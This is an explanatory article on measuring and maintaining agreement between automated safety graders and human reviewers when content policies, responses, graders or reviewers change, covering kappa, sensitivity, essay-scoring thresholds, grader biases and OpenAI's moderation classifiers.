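# Keeping automated graders in agreement with human reviewers when the policy changes

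## What can change when a grader is compared with human labels

Developers of AI models write a policy that sets out which outputs a model should not produce. The policy might forbid instructions for building a weapon but permit a general account of how the weapon works. Before a release, the developer measures compliance by collecting hundreds or thousands of the model's responses to chosen prompts and deciding whether each one violates the policy. The model's compliance score is the share of responses that do not violate the policy.

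People can do this sorting, but human grading is slow and expensive, and the number of evaluations keeps growing. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives this usual reason for automating the work. Some automated graders are classifiers, which learn from examples that people have labelled. Others are general language models that receive the policy and the response in a prompt and return a verdict. Both kinds supply verdicts to a release gate, a check whose result can delay, restrict or stop the release of the model.

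A developer cannot tell from a grader's verdicts alone whether they are accurate, so it asks human reviewers to label a sample of the same responses under the same policy. It then counts how often the grader agrees with these reference labels. If the grader agrees often enough, it labels the remaining responses, and often those of later models too. UK AISI advises testing the grader on the specific task it will be used for, because some studies have found that graders favour long answers and answers from their own model family.

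A test of a grader against human labels covers one version of the policy, one batch of responses, one version of the grader and one group of reviewers. Any of these can change later while the developer still relies on the result.

### Four sources of change

A single policy revision can change many labels. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu and sorted them into four levels of risk. After a policy change, 10,000 of the same posts had a different label. This one-in-five share comes from a purpose-built test set, and the share may well be lower across all posts on the platform.

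Labels can also change when another organisation applies its own policy. In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's ShieldGemma Team took test images that outside researchers had labelled for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and relabelled them under Google's policies. So many images no longer counted as violations that, for two of the three categories, the team dropped its usual accuracy measure and instead reported how often a classifier left harmless images unflagged.

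Each label records whether a particular response violates a particular set of rules. When a rule change alters the verdict on a response, the old label becomes wrong, however careful the reviewer was. The other labels remain correct, but someone has to work out which ones they are, and according to *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), going back over existing data is often impractical.

The responses can also change, as when a new model gives longer answers or users bring new kinds of request. The labels on the old responses stay correct, but those responses are no longer a fair sample of what the grader receives. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term judge drift for a fixed grader's loss of agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. (Drift in the wider sense is any loss of agreement over time.) They induced judge drift using e-commerce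 chatbot conversations that human raters had scored from 1 to 5, abruptly changing the mix of scores after item 214 of 500. One grader used scoring rules that a language model had tuned to the earlier conversations. Its median error rose from 0.38 to 0.67 points across the change, although its prompt stayed the same, and for that stretch it did worse than the untuned prompt it had started from. Other tuned prompts lost much less accuracy, so the damage depended on how the grader had been tuned to the earlier conversations.

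Changes in the material being graded and changes in the policy need different fixes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) distinguishes the two, warning that anyone who later trains a model on its labelled Bluesky posts has to account for both shifts in what people write and changes in the platform's rules.

The grader may change while everything else stays the same. If it is a commercial language model, the provider can release a new version or alter a hidden prompt without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that an alarm could then mean that either the evaluated system or the grader has changed. To check the grader alone, a developer can have it re-grade an anchor set, a fixed set of items with frozen human labels. If its agreement with those labels changes, the developer can be sure that the grader has changed.

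Reviewers' judgments can change even when the reviewers are the same people. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 annotators to mark persuasion techniques in 30 dialogues each, then to mark the same 30 again after two weeks of other annotation work. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, even though annotators kept only 65% of their original labels on average across the techniques. Markiewicz and colleagues attribute part of the change to learning, and models trained on the second round of labels performed slightly better than models trained on the first. The earlier labels may therefore have been somewhat worse, though no change in the definitions had made them wrong.

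A new annotator can apply a different cut-off from existing ones. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an annotator who joined in the third round found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Exact agreement among three annotators fell from 0.62 in the previous round to 0.39. The third round also introduced a more explicit decision rule, so the fall has more than one possible cause. The gap between the new annotator and the returning pair is easier to interpret because all three worked in the same round under the same rule.

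The material being reviewed can also change how reviewers label. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* discusses research in which people looking for rare targets typically become more reluctant to call anything positive, although one experiment found the opposite. As a model improves, its reviewers have fewer violations to find, and that alone could shift their cut-off for calling something a violation.

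It can be hard to tell a change in the reviewers from a change in the policy. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term criteria drift for the way people revise their criteria while grading a language model's outputs. The Bluesky annotators did something similar when they disagreed on 31 posts in one batch, settled 21 by discussion, and refined the guidelines as they did so. Once a new interpretation goes into the guidelines, it is a policy change, and earlier labels need to be rechecked.

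### How to measure agreement

Four counts are enough for all the usual measures. Treat a violation as the positive case. Among *N* responses, let *a* be the number that grader and reviewers both mark as violations, *b* the number that only the grader flags, *c* the number that only the reviewers mark, and *d* the number that both pass. Then:

- agreement = (*a* + *d*) / *N*, the share of responses on which grader and reference label coincide
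- sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of true violations that the grader flags
- specificity = *d* / (*b* + *d*), the share of compliant responses that it passes
- precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of its flags that are right

Some agreement would arise even if grader and reviewers labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{(a+b)(a+c) + (c+d)(b+d)}{N^2}$$

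Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the grader and the human reviewers each apply the label "violation". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe two hypothetical obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so random labelling at those rates would produce 52% agreement (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Vanbelle and her co-authors find this figure easier to understand in terms of disagreement, since it means the two doctors disagree 0.31 times as often as they would by chance.

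Correcting for chance agreement matters most when violations are rare, because almost all raw agreement then comes from compliant responses that the grader and the human reviewer both passed. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), which studies posts from Myanmar, gives an extreme example in which one of 100 posts is hate speech. One annotator finds it and the other passes all 100, so they agree on 99% of the posts but have a kappa of exactly 0.

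Raw agreement and kappa can rank two comparisons in opposite orders. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) compared a language-model grader with human labels on two sets of prompts and responses. Agreement was higher on the second set than on the first (0.930 versus 0.919), but kappa was lower (0.766 versus 0.838). Solving the formula for *p*<sub>e</sub> shows that kappa was lower because chance alone would have produced agreement of about 70% on the second set, compared with about 50% on the first.

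Kappa still combines misses and false alarms into one number, and graders often make far more of one error than the other. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback that other models had written on faulty computer programs. They accepted at least 96% of the good feedback but rejected at most 25% of the bad. When most of the feedback is good, a grader like that will show high agreement while missing most of the bad feedback. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of grammatical knowledge. Automated validators agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of sentence pairs but found only 9 to 20% of the pairs the check was meant to find, compared with 47% for a single human judge.

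### An invented example: exempting translations

Suppose a developer has stored 400 responses from a model. Reviewers apply policy 1 and find 40 violations. The grader flags 42 responses, and 38 of those flags are right. The developer then adopts policy 2, which no longer counts translating a text supplied by the user as a violation. Twelve of the 40 violations are such translations, so they become compliant. The developer leaves the grader unchanged, and it still flags 11 of the 12. These numbers are made up, but OpenAI's release evaluations include a real case involving translations.

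| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations according to reviewers | 40 | 28 |
| Responses the grader flags | 42 | 42 |
| Correct flags | 38 | 27 |
| False alarms | 4 | 15 |
| Missed violations | 2 | 1 |
| Agreement | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 96% |
| Specificity | 99% | 96% |
| Precision | 90% | 64% |
| Agreement on the 12 translations | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
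| Compliance score from reviewers | 90% | 93% |
| Compliance score from the grader | 89.5% | 89.5% |

For policy 1, chance agreement is 0.105 × 0.10 + 0.895 × 0.90 = 0.816, so kappa is (0.985 − 0.816) / 0.184 = 0.92. For policy 2, chance agreement is 0.105 × 0.07 + 0.895 × 0.93 = 0.840, and kappa is 0.75.

Suppose the developer requires agreement of 95% and a kappa of 0.70, a value familiar from automated essay scoring. The grader meets both requirements, even though the revision has had no effect on its verdicts. Its flip rate, which *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) defines as the share of verdicts that change when only the policy does, is zero, when 11 verdicts should have changed. Sensitivity has even risen slightly, because one of the two violations the grader used to miss was a translation, which no longer counts as a violation. Precision has fallen to 64%, but the developer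 can tell from that figure only that something is producing false alarms. Finding the cause requires looking at the translations separately.

A fresh random sample is a poor way to find them. If reviewers re-label 50 of the 400 responses, they can expect one or two of the 12 translations in their sample, and the chance of drawing none is about one in five. It is better to have reviewers label the responses that the revision affects and to report agreement on those separately.

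Keeping the old labels is even worse. The unchanged grader still has a kappa of 0.92 against the policy 1 labels. A second grader that differs only in passing all 12 translations, as policy 2 requires, would have a kappa of 0.91 against the new labels but only 0.74 against the old ones. A developer who compared the two graders on the old labels would therefore choose the one that misgrades the translations.

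Real graders show the same unevenness. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a human rater and an automated judge assigned the same category to 72 of 105 responses, with a kappa of 0.564. The judge matched 35 of the 38 responses that the human labelled as compliance with the request, but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. There was only one human rater, so some of the mismatch may come from the rater rather than the judge. Even so, agreement varied far too much between categories for the overall figure to describe it.

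Sandoval and Topcu tested something closer to a policy revision. They added a clause that makes it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Two of their three classifiers had never been trained on such a rule. On one dataset, those two caught violations of the new clause about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the clauses they had learned. The third classifier, whose training had covered such a rule, caught 91% of these violations. A language model applying the written policy produced the labels for this test, so the size of the gap is less certain than it would be with human labels. The gap is also much milder than the failure in the invented example, where the grader gets 11 of the 12 affected responses wrong.

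A separate problem is that the reviewers' compliance score in the table rose even though the model did not change. They judged that it complied in 90% of the 400 responses under policy 1 and in 93% of the same responses under policy 2. The increase comes entirely from the exemption, but it would look like progress on a chart of the two scores. The grader's own score is still 89.5%, so it now understates compliance by 3.5 points instead of 0.5. That is enough to block a release if the required score is 92%.

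The comparison is easier to misread when a new model replaces the old one. Suppose reviewers find that the new model complies 91% of the time under policy 2, and the recorded figure for its predecessor is 90%, measured under the old policy. If the predecessor would score 93% under policy 2, the new model is worse, even though its score is higher than the one on record. The developer can find this out only by having the predecessor's responses relabelled under policy 2.

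## How much agreement is enough: essay scoring and statistical tests of graders

The kappa of 0.70 in the translation example comes from automated essay scoring, where researchers had to decide how good a grader must be long before language models existed. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has an essay-scoring engine called e-rater. It measures features such as organisation and grammar and combines them to predict the score a human rater would give.

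### The essay-scoring criteria

In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, gave guidelines for using such engines alongside human raters in high-stakes tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate the numerical criteria:

- a quadratic weighted kappa (or a correlation) of at least 0.70 between machine and human scores
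- a loss of less than 0.10 compared with the weighted kappa between two human raters
- a gap of less than 0.15 standard deviations between the average machine score and the average human score

Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of kappa for scores on a scale. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. The weighted version squares the gap between the two scores, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap:

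$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here *O*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of essays that get score *i* from the human and score *j* from the machine. *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the share that would get that pair of scores by chance, given how often the human awards each score and how often the machine does.

Suppose a human rater scores 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 6, and 20 essays get a 1, 20 get a 2, and so on up to 5. Engine A gives a 3 to ten of the essays the human scored 2, and a 2 to ten of those the human scored 3. Engine B gives a 5 to ten of the human's 1s and a 1 to ten of the human's 5s. Engine C scores every essay one point higher than the human did.

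| | Engine A | Engine B | Engine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Gap in average score (standard deviations) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

Engines A and B have the same agreement and the same ordinary kappa, but B is a worse grader because its errors are larger. Pairing the scores at random would give an average squared gap of 4. Engine A's average squared gap is 0.2, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 0.2/4, or 0.95. Engine B's average squared gap is 3.2, so its weighted kappa is 0.20.

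Engine C shows why the gap in average scores needs a separate limit. It is off by one point on every essay, yet its weighted kappa is 0.80 because one-point errors are small compared with the errors that randomly pairing the scores would produce. The gap between its average score and the human average is almost five times the limit.

Casabianca and colleagues trace the figure of 0.70 to the share of variance it implies. A correlation of 0.70 means the engine accounts for about half of the variation in human scores (0.70² = 0.49), and the rest is error. The choice of half is a convention, and the calculation does not include the harm a wrong score does to a candidate.

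The limit on how far an engine's agreement with humans may fall below the agreement between humans matters when human raters agree very well. If two raters reach 0.90, an engine at 0.75 passes the 0.70 rule but makes many errors that a second human would have avoided. An engine can also agree with a human better than another human does, because its scoring doesn't vary from day to day. On one question in Casabianca and colleagues' data, the correlation between two human raters was 0.82, and their figures imply a correlation of about 0.90 between the engine and a single rater. Human agreement is therefore a useful reference point for a threshold, and a developer can even adjust the threshold each week as human agreement changes.

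A small average gap can hide larger gaps for subgroups that cancel out. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between e-rater and human averages for some demographic groups taking the GRE. Williamson and colleagues count effects on subgroups among the essential evidence, and ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes how staff weighed them in one case study. On one question the gap for a subgroup was 0.12 standard deviations. Staff accepted it because the group was small and a review of the question found no fairness problem. On another question the gap was 0.145, and staff stopped using the question for reported scores because the group was large, the effect on those scores was substantial and the wording looked troublesome. Both gaps are below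 0.15, so staff were evidently stricter about subgroups than about the whole population. The nearest equivalent for a safety grader would be a separate check for each clause of the policy and each language.

### Does 0.70 suit a safety grader?

One reason to hesitate before borrowing the figure is that Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for engines that complement human raters. ETS describes two common ways of combining human and machine scores. One takes a weighted average. The other uses the machine score as a check and adds another human rating whenever the two scores differ by too much. A grader that labels thousands of responses alone has no human scores to offset or flag its errors.

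Because the scales also differ, a kappa of 0.70 describes quite different performance in essay scoring and in policy grading. Engine A's high score came from the leniency of weighted kappa towards near misses. A policy grader cannot benefit from that leniency, because it returns only "violation" or "no violation". Every disagreement then has the same size, and weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

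An essay question is also usually a small part of a test. The one Casabianca and colleagues studied contributed under 5% of the available points, so other questions diluted its errors. If the same grader supplies every verdict in a violation rate, no other scores dilute that grader's errors.

ETS itself now holds that there is generally no single acceptable threshold, and that the choice depends on the test's design, how the scores are used and the harm that wrong decisions could do. Casabianca and colleagues say many people still use the old criteria. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, lists exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its metrics.

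ETS researchers have also proposed a different measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the machine score with the "true" score, meaning the average that a response would get from a large number of human raters:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error in predicting the true score}}{\text{variance of the true scores}}$$

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the engine does no better than giving every response the average score. Inconsistent human ratings lower weighted kappa but not PRMSE, although estimating PRMSE requires a sample in which several people have rated the same response. The two measures can conflict badly. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a weighted kappa of 0.86, a negligible average gap and a PRMSE of only 0.25. ETS's guidance gives separate advice for PRMSE values below 0.70, from 0.70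 to 0.95, and above 0.95.

To find out what a given PRMSE means for candidates, Casabianca and colleagues deliberately degraded the scores from an accurate engine. Using an English proficiency test taken by 11,532 people, they altered the machine scores on one question by weakening their correlation with the true scores, shifting their average or stretching their scale. After each change, they recalculated the final test scores. Their resulting guidelines depend on the length and stakes of the test. An AI developer could do something similar by adding errors to a set of trusted labels until the release decision changes. This would give the developer a reason for choosing a particular threshold, which they don't have for 0.70 in this setting.

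### Old essays, new tasks

The criteria assume that human scores mean the same thing from year to year. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) studies the usual check on this assumption. When a testing organisation reuses a question, current raters re-score answers from the earlier test, and analysts compare the new scores with the originals.

In one of ETS's case studies, staff made this comparison separately for each point on a five-point scale. If essays that originally received a 2 now averaged above 2.25 or below 1.75, staff flagged the question for rater drift and then looked for a remedy, such as more training or clearer instructions.

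The rule can raise false alarms at the ends of the scale, where errors can go in only one direction. Suppose a second rater, no stricter than the first, would give a 4 to 30% of the essays that first received a 5. The new average is then 4.7, and the rule flags the question even though nobody's standards have changed. Comparing the shift with the ordinary difference between two raters working at the same time would avoid this.

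The engine can also help monitor the raters. Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014), in *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, found that tracking the gap between e-rater and human scores helped keep the meaning of GRE writing scores consistent. This works because, as ETS points out, its engines give identical essays identical scores until someone changes the model. Human raters also check the engine, since they can notice new kinds of response that it was never built to score.

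An automated grader needs a new evaluation when the task changes. ETS advises re-evaluating the parts of an engine regularly, and updating them if the skills being measured or the people taking the test change notably. It also warns against generalising from a few tasks to all of them. In *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012), Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues built some models for individual essay questions and others that covered many questions. A model that covers many questions can score a new one without a fresh set of training essays, but only human scores on that question can show whether the model's scores are accurate.

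A new scoring rubric causes more trouble than a new question. ETS builds all its engines to predict human ratings, so an engine trained on ratings from the old rubric keeps predicting ratings under that rubric. A safety classifier trained on labels from an earlier policy has the same problem. A developer can give a prompted language model the new policy immediately, but still needs new labels to check its output.

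Reference labels need maintenance as well. ETS regularly has raters score exemplars, which are responses that already have an agreed score. In one testing programme, staff rechecked the agreed score of any exemplar on which exact agreement fell below 60%. In another, the limit was 70% for questions scored from 0 to 2 and 80% for questions scored 0 or 1. If the agreed score was wrong, staff replaced the exemplar. An anchor set for a safety grader could go out of date in the same way.

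Language models are starting to score essays too. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) propose best practices for collecting evidence that these models' scores are valid, because the models differ from engines built on hand-designed features.

### Separating bias from noise

An agreement figure gives no clue to why a grader and a human disagree. At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a statistical model that estimates the causes and evaluates the AI models at the same time. In a simple version, a human and an automated grader both score responses from two models, A and B:

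$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_{\text{grader}} + \beta_2 X_{\text{model}}$$

The quantity φ is an unobserved rating on a continuous scale. *X*<sub>grader</sub> is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, and *X*<sub>model</sub> is +1 for a response from model A and −1 for one from model B. Cut-points divide the continuous scale into the scores that graders give. A φ between the third and fourth cut-points corresponds to a score of 4, although the statistical model allows for some randomness. The analyst fits this model to the data and gets a range of plausible values for each β. Twice β<sub>1</sub> is the difference in severity between the two graders, and twice β<sub>2</sub> is the difference in quality between models A and B.

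Adding terms to the statistical model can separate more biases. An effect for each pairing of grader and AI model can show whether a grader favours answers from its own model family. Effects for individual questions can show which are hard and which the graders disagree on. A term for length detects a preference for long answers. With several human and several automated graders, the analyst can estimate each group's average severity and how far each member departs from it. The method also works with pass-or-fail verdicts, according to UK AISI, so it suits safety policies.

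All the results in *Skewed Score* come from simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how common these biases are in real graders. The most useful example involves Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that works for any number of graders. Alpha was below zero, which would normally suggest the scores were useless, but the fitted model attributed most of the disagreement to human graders giving consistently higher scores. When Dubois and colleagues removed that constant difference, alpha rose substantially.

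A developer may be able to correct a constant difference in severity between the grader and human reviewers by moving the grader's cut-off, but this will not help if the grader's verdicts are erratic.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter. They mention a common convention that treats effects between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale as negligible. That range may be too wide for a release gate, because a shift of 0.18 raises a violation rate of 5% to about 5.9%, which could put a model over the limit.

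An analyst could adapt the same approach to policy revisions by adding the policy version as a predictor. If a revision changed the human verdicts but not the grader's, the difference between them would vary with the version. As with agreement, the analyst would need a separate estimate for the responses that the revision affects.

### Simple prompts and superficial cues

Developers can also try to make the grader itself more accurate. At RAND, an American research institute, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of setting one up:

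- giving the model a single rubric
- having a language model refine the rubric
- turning the rubric into a list of items
- breaking it down into a hierarchy of smaller criteria
- using a program called DSPy to search for a better prompt

They tested these methods with five language models on four sets of expert-graded responses. One set contained argumentative essays, two covered biology, and the fourth, HarmBench, tested whether models could be led into producing harmful content. They measured the average distance between the grader's score and the expert's, normalised so that different scales could be compared.

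The single rubric did best, cutting the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. These baselines included Prometheus, a model made for grading, on HarmBench and the small model GPT-4.1 Nano on one of the biology sets. Refining the rubric and searching for a better prompt often added noise or overfitted the prompt to the synthetic examples used to develop it. The tuned scoring rules in *PromptOps* had a similar weakness. A plain rubric is also easier to update when a policy changes, because a developer can replace the text without repeating an optimisation.

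The 9 to 25 points measure improvement over particular baselines, so they do not show that the remaining error is small enough for a release decision. Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot with non-expert human graders on the essays and one of the biology sets. The best single-rubric grader did as well as these people, and sometimes better, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The pilot did not include HarmBench, and matching non-experts would be a low standard for a grader that has to apply a detailed safety policy. Dev and colleagues encourage developers to validate graders against domain experts before using them.

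A grader may agree closely with experts for the wrong reason. Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a grader could do well on many test sets by treating an apology as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models for habits of this kind. The models compared pairs of responses to 576 safety-related prompts and judged which was safer. Their verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 62 to 71% of the time.

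Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then paired each response with a copy of itself that began with an apology. The two were equally harmful or harmless, so the right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time. In a more realistic test, they added apologies to all of one model's responses and compared them with another model's. This changed the first model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to about 30 points.

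Agreement with humans did not predict resistance to these cues. The larger Llama 3 model agreed with humans more often than the smaller one, but apologies swayed it more in the test with identical content. The larger of the two Claude 3 models also agreed more often, but apologies swayed it less. A panel of three models chosen to offset one another's biases was more robust than the individual models, but apologies and order still affected it.

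The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the human annotators had more detailed guidance than the models did, so the percentages may not apply to current graders. A developer can easily repeat the experiment on a current grader by adding an apology to responses that reviewers have already labelled and counting how many of the grader's verdicts change. This check matters most when a new model refuses in a different style.

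Another easy check is to run the grader twice on the same responses. Some of the models in *Safer or Luckier?* changed their verdicts between runs on up to 5.7% of comparisons, even with settings meant to make their output repeatable. Their overall results moved by less than one percentage point because the changes mostly cancelled out, but grading an anchor set only once could still produce a false alarm.

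### Correcting the violation rate

A release decision usually depends on a violation rate, and a grader's errors distort that rate in a predictable way. Let *p* be the true rate and *q* the share of responses that the grader flags. The flags consist of the violations it catches and the compliant responses it flags by mistake:

$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate:

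$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97.9%:

| True violation rate | Rate the grader reports | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 96.0% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 97.5% | 0.32 |
| 0% | 2.1% | 97.9% | 0 |

At a true rate of 5%, the missed violations and false alarms cancel out, so the grader looks perfectly calibrated. If a new model cuts the true rate fivefold, to 1%, the reported rate falls by less than half. No model could pass a 2% limit on the reported rate, because false alarms alone produce 2.1%.

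Kappa falls from 0.58 to 0.32 between the first two rows, although the grader is equally accurate in both. A developer with a fixed kappa threshold might therefore reject a grader only because the model it evaluates has improved. Sensitivity and specificity are better for setting thresholds because they do not depend directly on how common violations are.

The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity, measured on earlier responses, also hold for the new model. Suppose the new model's violations are subtler and the grader catches only 40% of them. If the true rate is 5%, the reported rate is then 4.0%, and the formula lowers it to 3.3% because it still uses a sensitivity of 60%. Small changes in specificity matter even more when violations are rare. With a true rate of 1%, a fall in specificity from 97.9% to 97.0% raises the corrected estimate to 2.5%.

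A policy change can also make the assumption false. In the 400-response example, correcting the grader's violation rate with its error rates under policy 1 gives 10%. That is the correct rate under policy 1, but the rate under policy 2 is 7%.

Correction also magnifies sampling error. In the example the denominator is 0.579, so random error in *q* becomes about 1.7 times as large. If the grader flags 2.7% of 1,000 responses, the corrected estimate is 1%, with a 95% margin of roughly plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. That margin assumes sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, but in practice they are also estimates.

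### How many labels are enough

Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure, because only true violations provide evidence about it. A grader with 90% sensitivity would have a 0.90²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of catching 29 violations in a row. A developer whose grader catches all 29 can therefore claim a sensitivity above 90% with 95% confidence. Claiming a sensitivity above 95% requires 59 violations, all caught, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. If the grader misses one violation, the required numbers rise to 46 and 93.

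Finding the violations takes most of the labeling. If 1% of responses are violations, reviewers have to label about 5,900 randomly chosen responses to find 59. Establishing specificity takes far fewer labels, because almost every response is compliant. If a grader passes all 299 compliant responses in a sample, the result supports a specificity above 99%.

A policy revision makes the search even harder. If the revised clause accounts for a tenth of all violations, a developer sampling at random would need about 59,000 labels to find 59 violations of that clause. The developer would have to look for them deliberately, for instance by writing prompts designed to provoke them. Sensitivity would then be measured only on the kinds of violations those prompts produce, and 59 variations on one prompt would be much weaker evidence than 59 separate cases.

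Reviewers need to check responses that the grader flags and also label a random sample of those it passes. Checking only the flagged responses would take less effort and still measure precision, but it would not reveal missed violations, which are all among the responses that the grader passed. Before calculating sensitivity, the developer has to weight the two samples by the number of responses each represents.

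## OpenAI's content moderation: from retrained classifiers to models that read the policy

A shortage of violations to label also shaped OpenAI's early moderation work. Among the user prompts the company sampled for its 2022 classifier, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built that classifier from human labels. In 2023 the company instead put the policy text into a prompt for GPT-4, and in 2025 it released models trained to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. Each design made it less work to put a policy revision into effect, but didn't reduce the work of checking it.

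### A classifier that learned from labels

Markov and colleagues sorted undesired content into five categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. They split three of these into subcategories. Hateful content, for example, ranged from neutral mentions of a group, which were allowed, through derogatory stereotypes to calls for violence. The classifier produced eight scores between 0 and 1, five for the categories and three for the most severe kinds of sexual, hateful and violent content.

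Annotators labelled content using written instructions, and the classifier learned to reproduce their labels without the policy text as input. When the instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgment, so OpenAI held regular calibration sessions on borderline cases and on items where outside annotators and its own auditors disagreed. Staff then added definitions and examples to the instructions. Some of these additions probably changed the correct label for items that annotators had already labelled.

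OpenAI also audited the labels. With violations so rare, simple agreement between annotators and auditors was of little use. For each category, auditors instead checked 10 items that annotators had labelled as undesired and 10 that the classifier had given a probability above 50%. They summarised the result with an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and ignores the items that both sides pass. In the notation used earlier, with the annotator in the grader's place and the auditor supplying the reference labels:

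$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

This audit could catch careless annotators, but it would have been weak at catching those who had overlooked a policy change. Suppose OpenAI had widened the self-harm category to include tips for extreme dieting. Annotators still following the old instructions would have passed these posts, and a classifier trained on old labels would have given them low scores, so the posts would have been missing from both groups of 10. An audit after a policy revision also needs items chosen because the new clause applies to them.

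Another check could similarly miss labels that a policy change had made wrong. OpenAI periodically split its training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. Items whose labels contradicted the model's prediction were treated as suspect. Auditors reviewed a random sample of them, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the suspect items. This procedure finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest. If every label follows the old policy, both models learn that policy, so their predictions won't contradict a label because it is outdated.

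### What a changed category cost

Markov and colleagues give no price for changing a category, but their label counts allow a rough estimate. One of their experiments used about 90,000 public examples, 69,000 synthetic ones and 60,000 labelled samples from OpenAI's own traffic. The samples from real traffic mattered most. Performance on self-harm rose from 0.063 with public data alone to 0.086 with the synthetic examples added, then to 0.621 with the traffic samples. (The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. A perfect classifier scores 1.)

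Narrowing a category takes less work than widening it, because only items already labelled as violations can become compliant. In a separate experiment on selecting items to label, violence made up about 10% of the selected samples. If the 60,000 traffic samples had the same mix, exempting some kinds of violence would mean rereading about 6,000 of them. Widening the category could mean searching the other 54,000, since the newly forbidden items would be among those that annotators had passed. OpenAI would have to retrain the classifier after either change.

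Detailed labels can save some of this work. If annotators have recorded the subcategory of each sexual text, a developer that decides to permit legal erotica can convert the old labels automatically. This doesn't work when the revision depends on a distinction the subcategories don't capture, such as the exemption for translations in the earlier example.

OpenAI also used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next, to find new examples of rare categories efficiently. The system scored a large random pool of traffic and picked some items at random, some with high scores and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In an experiment, Markov and colleagues started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, choosing about 2,000 items from a pool of 500,000 each time. About 40% of the items chosen this way had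 at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of items chosen at random.

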